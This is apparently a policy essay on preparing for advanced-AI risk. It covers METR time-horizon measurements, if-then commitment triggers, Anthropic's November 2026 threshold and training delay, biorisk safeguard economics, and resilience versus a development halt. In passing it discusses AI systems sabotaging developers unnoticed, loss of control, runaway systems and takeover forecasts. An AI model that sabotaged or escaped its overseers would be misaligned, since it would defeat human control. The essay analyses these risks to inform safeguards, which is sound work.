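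Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capability is getting harder to measure. One reason is that AI systems are becoming too capable for the existing tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that early in 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added longer tasks, but testing people on them is expensive, because two people who each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks need 3,200 hours in total.

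Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. Yet METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast, although the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed. Planners should therefore be slow to revise their plans after a single measurement.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis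 could not test.

More seriously, the trend may not apply outside the tests. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train a system to improve. AI systems do worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

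In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI systems can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

This large gap in level does not necessarily mean a large gap in growth rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its coding agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A rough calculation from these figures gives a doubling time of three to five months for the length of task the agents could complete at a given success rate, consistent with METR's estimate. But Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability.

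The planner should choose between these measures based on the hazard. An AI system that succeeds only occasionally may be enough for a hacker who can retry after each failure, but a system trying to sabotage its developer unnoticed would need to be much more reliable.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a different signpost. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

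### What incident records can show

Planners can also consult several databases that collect reports of harm from AI and of near misses. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, considers them useful for choosing which scenarios to plan for. Even a minor incident proves that a certain kind of failure can happen, possibly one that analysts had left out of their models.

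Databases of AI incidents are of limited use for estimating a rate, because the share of incidents recorded can change, as it can with wars, and the use of AI is growing. Suppose a database receives 100 reports one year and 600 the next. If use has tripled and the share reported has doubled, AI is no more dangerous per use than before, though it does three times as much harm in total. Without figures for use and reporting, the planner cannot tell whether the rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

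The absence of a catastrophe from the record is weak evidence too. By the rule of three, three years without one rule out only rates above one a year, and today's systems differ so much from those of three years ago that even this conclusion may be too strong. Near misses would provide more information if someone could estimate how close each one came to disaster, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. But AI planners would have to make these estimates with rough models, because they have nothing as detailed as the Commission's models of reactors.

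Another gap is that incident databases sort failures by cause and harm but not by remedy, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. It would help the planner to know who noticed each incident, how long that took, and who had the power to stop it. She could then estimate the detection delay for her own triggers from real cases.

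### If-then commitments and their timing

Under an if-then commitment, a company or government agrees in advance to take specified measures if an AI system shows a specified dangerous capability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues explain that this approach is attractive because the parties can settle who will act and how without having to predict when. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that Mengesha reviewed all used such triggers, and they included promises to withhold a system until the required safeguards were ready.

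These triggers work like those on the Thames, except that the sea rises by a few millimetres a year while AI capability multiplies. The margin below the dangerous level therefore has to be a ratio:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−(D + L)/d)

Here D is the detection delay, L is the lead time of the safeguards, and d is the doubling time. Suppose a company tests its systems every three months and needs six months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a system passes the trigger just after a test, and the safeguards aren't working until nine months later. If the measured capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 5.7-fold in that time (2.5 doublings), so the trigger must be below the dangerous level by that factor.

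For illustration, suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work.

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 66 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 28 hours |
| 1.8 months | 32-fold | 5 hours |

On these assumptions, and using METR's doubling time, the best public models have almost reached the trigger. If the models might be 2.3 times more capable than their test results indicate, the trigger should have been set at about 12 hours, which they have already passed. Companies also have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones. If they are three months ahead, a trigger based on tests of public models has to be lower by a further factor of 1.8.

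The planner can set a higher trigger by acting faster. With monthly tests and safeguards that can be installed within a month, capability grows only 1.5-fold before the safeguards work, so the trigger can be at 109 hours. The company could also stop improving its systems when it reaches the trigger. Capability would then grow only during the three months between tests, which allows a trigger of 90 hours. Stopping would limit the company's own systems but not those of a rival that carries on.

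All these figures depend on the invented 160 hours. Nobody knows which time horizon is dangerous, or whether any single horizon is, because capability is only a proxy for risk. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write certain kinds of code, so an average may not show whether a system has the one ability an attack needs. The risk also depends on who has access to the system, what they want, and how well others can defend themselves. A better filter against misuse can lower the risk even while the time horizon keeps rising, and the theft of a model can raise the risk suddenly. Planners should therefore monitor security and safeguards as well as test scores.

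Uncertainty about the dangerous level also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha describes experiments in which people could prevent a shared disaster by pooling enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. This suggests that AI companies may do better with a somewhat arbitrary trigger that everyone can observe than with a more accurate one that they dispute.

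Even a clear trigger is weak if nobody outside the company can check whether it has been met. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues report that the companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a company has crossed one. Mengesha adds that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. This is understandable, since one company's caution achieves less if its rivals show none, but it means the least careful developer can weaken the others' commitments.

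### Anthropic's threshold and training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic acted on one of these triggers, the threshold in its safety policy for research accelerated by AI. Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). By then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

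In August Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold and invited METR to examine that judgment. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) on easily measured tasks. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR had considered and rejected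 the simplest version of this explanation, that Anthropic was just using more computing power. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also worry that METR needs the company's cooperation to do such work at all.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

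Acting on an expectation is sensible when capability grows this fast. If Anthropic had waited to observe a doubled rate, it would have needed months of data to distinguish a 1.3-fold speed-up from a twofold one, and by then its models would have been several times more capable. Because the wording was "expect", it could act without settling that question. But the company decides what it expects. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of new safeguards could say it expected slower progress, and outsiders would find it hard to prove it wrong.

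Twenty days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he explains that Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves more as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

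Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. At METR's doubling time, a six-week halt to all progress would have prevented a 30% increase in the time horizon, while a halt of two or three days would prevent an increase of less than 2%.

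Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants lawmakers to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

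These are the group's median estimates. They have wide ranges and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The 14-day rule could therefore matter more than the training delay reported in the headlines.

Anthropic's stated purpose for the six weeks was to finish its security work before training the model, so they can be judged on that as well as on the delay in dangerous capabilities. In the terms of the timing test, Anthropic was catching up on lead time. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether it succeeded. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows the original training date and decides when its security is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. This makes the delay more likely to be real, because false statements to investors can be illegal, but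 it doesn't show that the safeguards are adequate.

### A decision about engineered epidemics

Planning safeguards against biological misuse is a narrower problem, and forecasts provide usable numbers for it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several expert teams at solving problems in virology experiments.

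In a separate question, forecasters were asked to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two safeguards, the institute reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The first safeguard would require AI companies to prevent users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and the second would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

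The table assumes the yearly risk stays the same for ten years. Expected deaths are calculated using the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic and at most one epidemic a year.

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk | Expected deaths in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 14.0% | 15,000 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% | 12,500 |
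| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% | 4,000 |

The safeguards avert 8,500 expected deaths over the decade, or 850 a year. (Subtracting the 0.4% from the 1.5% would be a mistake, because the two forecasts assume different AI capabilities.) If a government would spend up to $10 million to prevent a death, it should be willing to pay up to $8.5 billion a year for the safeguards. Even if both forecasts are ten times too high, the safeguards are worth $850 million a year.

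The true value is probably higher, because some epidemics would kill many more than 100,000 people. If death tolls followed the heavy tail that Marani and colleagues fitted to past epidemics, capped at the world's population, the average toll would be about 6 million. The safeguards would then avert about 530,000 expected deaths over ten years. Natural epidemics may be a poor guide to engineered ones, but the planner doesn't need this larger figure if the minimum justifies the cost.

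It is less clear which row describes the present. The virology condition has already been met. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. A forecaster who stood by her conditional forecast would have to raise her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. She might reasonably decide instead that the test was a poorer sign of danger than she had thought. A few years without such an epidemic can't show which rate is right, since two years without one are 99.4% likely at the lower rate and 97.0% likely at the higher one.

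The influenza condition is much more demanding, and passing a test about laboratory problems does not show that AI has met it. If the real rate is still close to the baseline, the safeguards have less risk to remove. Cutting a 0.3% risk by the same proportion, 68%, would avert about 200 deaths a year and be worth about $2 billion.

These measures have drawbacks besides their cost. In the study's mitigation scenario, companies also had to keep their leading models closed, which would stop researchers and businesses from downloading and adapting them. Screening has fewer such drawbacks, and the United States now has a national policy on it, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. The planner would still need to check whether the policy amounts to the legal requirement the experts assumed.

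Experts forecast that AI would reach the virology threshold only after 2030. A government that had relied on that forecast and waited until shortly before 2030 to prepare these safeguards would have been more than four years late. For this hazard, installing the safeguards now makes more sense than waiting for a further trigger.

### Resilience, commitments or a halt

Planners disagree about the basic approach to the wider risks from AI. Some would strengthen society's ability to cope with whatever happens, some would rely on if-then commitments, and others would halt development soon.

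The best argument for general resilience is that prevention will sometimes fail, and in ways nobody predicted. If safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and there are 100 independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Preparing for the most likely scenario is not enough either. The British government ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but it did not plan for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19. The national security assessment behind that ranking also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues object that this excludes the kind of risk that advanced AI poses.

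One proposal offers a way to choose what to prepare without estimating probabilities. It covers four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. It divides each kind into eight types of scenario using three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. For each scenario, it assesses whether a government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and how much harm it would do to others. A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers to the same ratings.

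In a small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Governments could therefore start on these two before they agree about the risk. The result is tentative, since the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and each received at most two ratings. One exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%.

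Resilience can also reduce harm from hazards unrelated to AI, such as natural pandemics. In the epidemic example, a response that halved the deaths would save an expected 6,250 lives over ten years without the safeguards and 2,000 with them. Existing institutions could handle some parts of a biological attack or cyberattack at short notice. Loss of control over AI is harder to respond to, because in some of those scenarios 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response could fail if even one were missing. Relying on resilience alone would therefore lead to the greatest losses in a catastrophe from which people cannot recover.

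Mengesha explains why companies and governments invest too little in resilience even when it would be worth the cost. Everyone benefits, but whoever slows down or pays for spare capacity bears the cost. As a partial remedy, he proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned response to each one, and some would put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could reveal, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to shut down a runaway AI system.

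Such filings would also strengthen if-then commitments, which let people who disagree about the danger agree on a plan. Sceptics expect the trigger never to come, so they give up little by agreeing, and worried people get a firm response if it does come. People can also keep using AI in the meantime. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei, who argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, giving up the benefits before a specific danger appears would be wasteful.

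This approach fails if the trigger comes too late or the company ignores it. False alarms are also harmful because they lead people to relax the standards. A planner who relies on commitments is betting that dangerous capabilities will show up in tests, that someone will check the results, and that enough time will remain to respond.

Advocates of an early halt think this is a bad bet. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making superintelligent AI safe is likely to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, expects very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. If he is right, a process that takes nine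 months from trigger to safeguard could finish too late even if it began today.

Mother Jones reports that such short estimates are outliers even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Lifland partly accepts the concern about authoritarian states. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

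As a rough calculation, suppose that a one-year halt costs $1 trillion in delayed benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if it cuts the total chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. Removing all the risk up to 2030 would therefore not justify the cost, but a halt that permanently removed a fifth of the risk up to 2100 would break even. If people waste the year and the catastrophe merely happens a year later, the halt has saved very little.

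The approaches lose different things when the planner is wrong about how the danger will arrive:

| Approach | If the danger is small | If it grows slowly enough to detect | If it arrives within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resilience | Some spending, though much of it helps in other emergencies | Lives that prevention would have saved | Possibly everything, if no recovery is possible |
| If-then commitments | The cost of tests, preparation and false alarms | Little, if the triggers are low enough and companies obey them | The time needed to install safeguards |
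| Early halt | The benefits of AI during the halt, and perhaps a lead over rivals | Benefits that people could have had safely | Little if everyone stops, but the lead if others continue |

The choice between commitments and a halt depends on how quickly the danger would develop as well as how likely it is. Two people who both put the total risk at 10% could disagree about a halt because one expects years of warning and the other expects weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi advises that a plan should work if the crucial events come in 2027 and include a fallback in case they take longer.

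Preparing the power to halt before deciding whether to use it would help under all three approaches. In the pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, the only additional capabilities that existential scenarios needed, compared with less severe ones, were those for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that already has these capabilities needs much less lead time, so it can set a later trigger and accept fewer false alarms. Amodei and Lifland, though opponents, partly agree on this. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and Lifland supports that power, although he expects disputes about when to use it.
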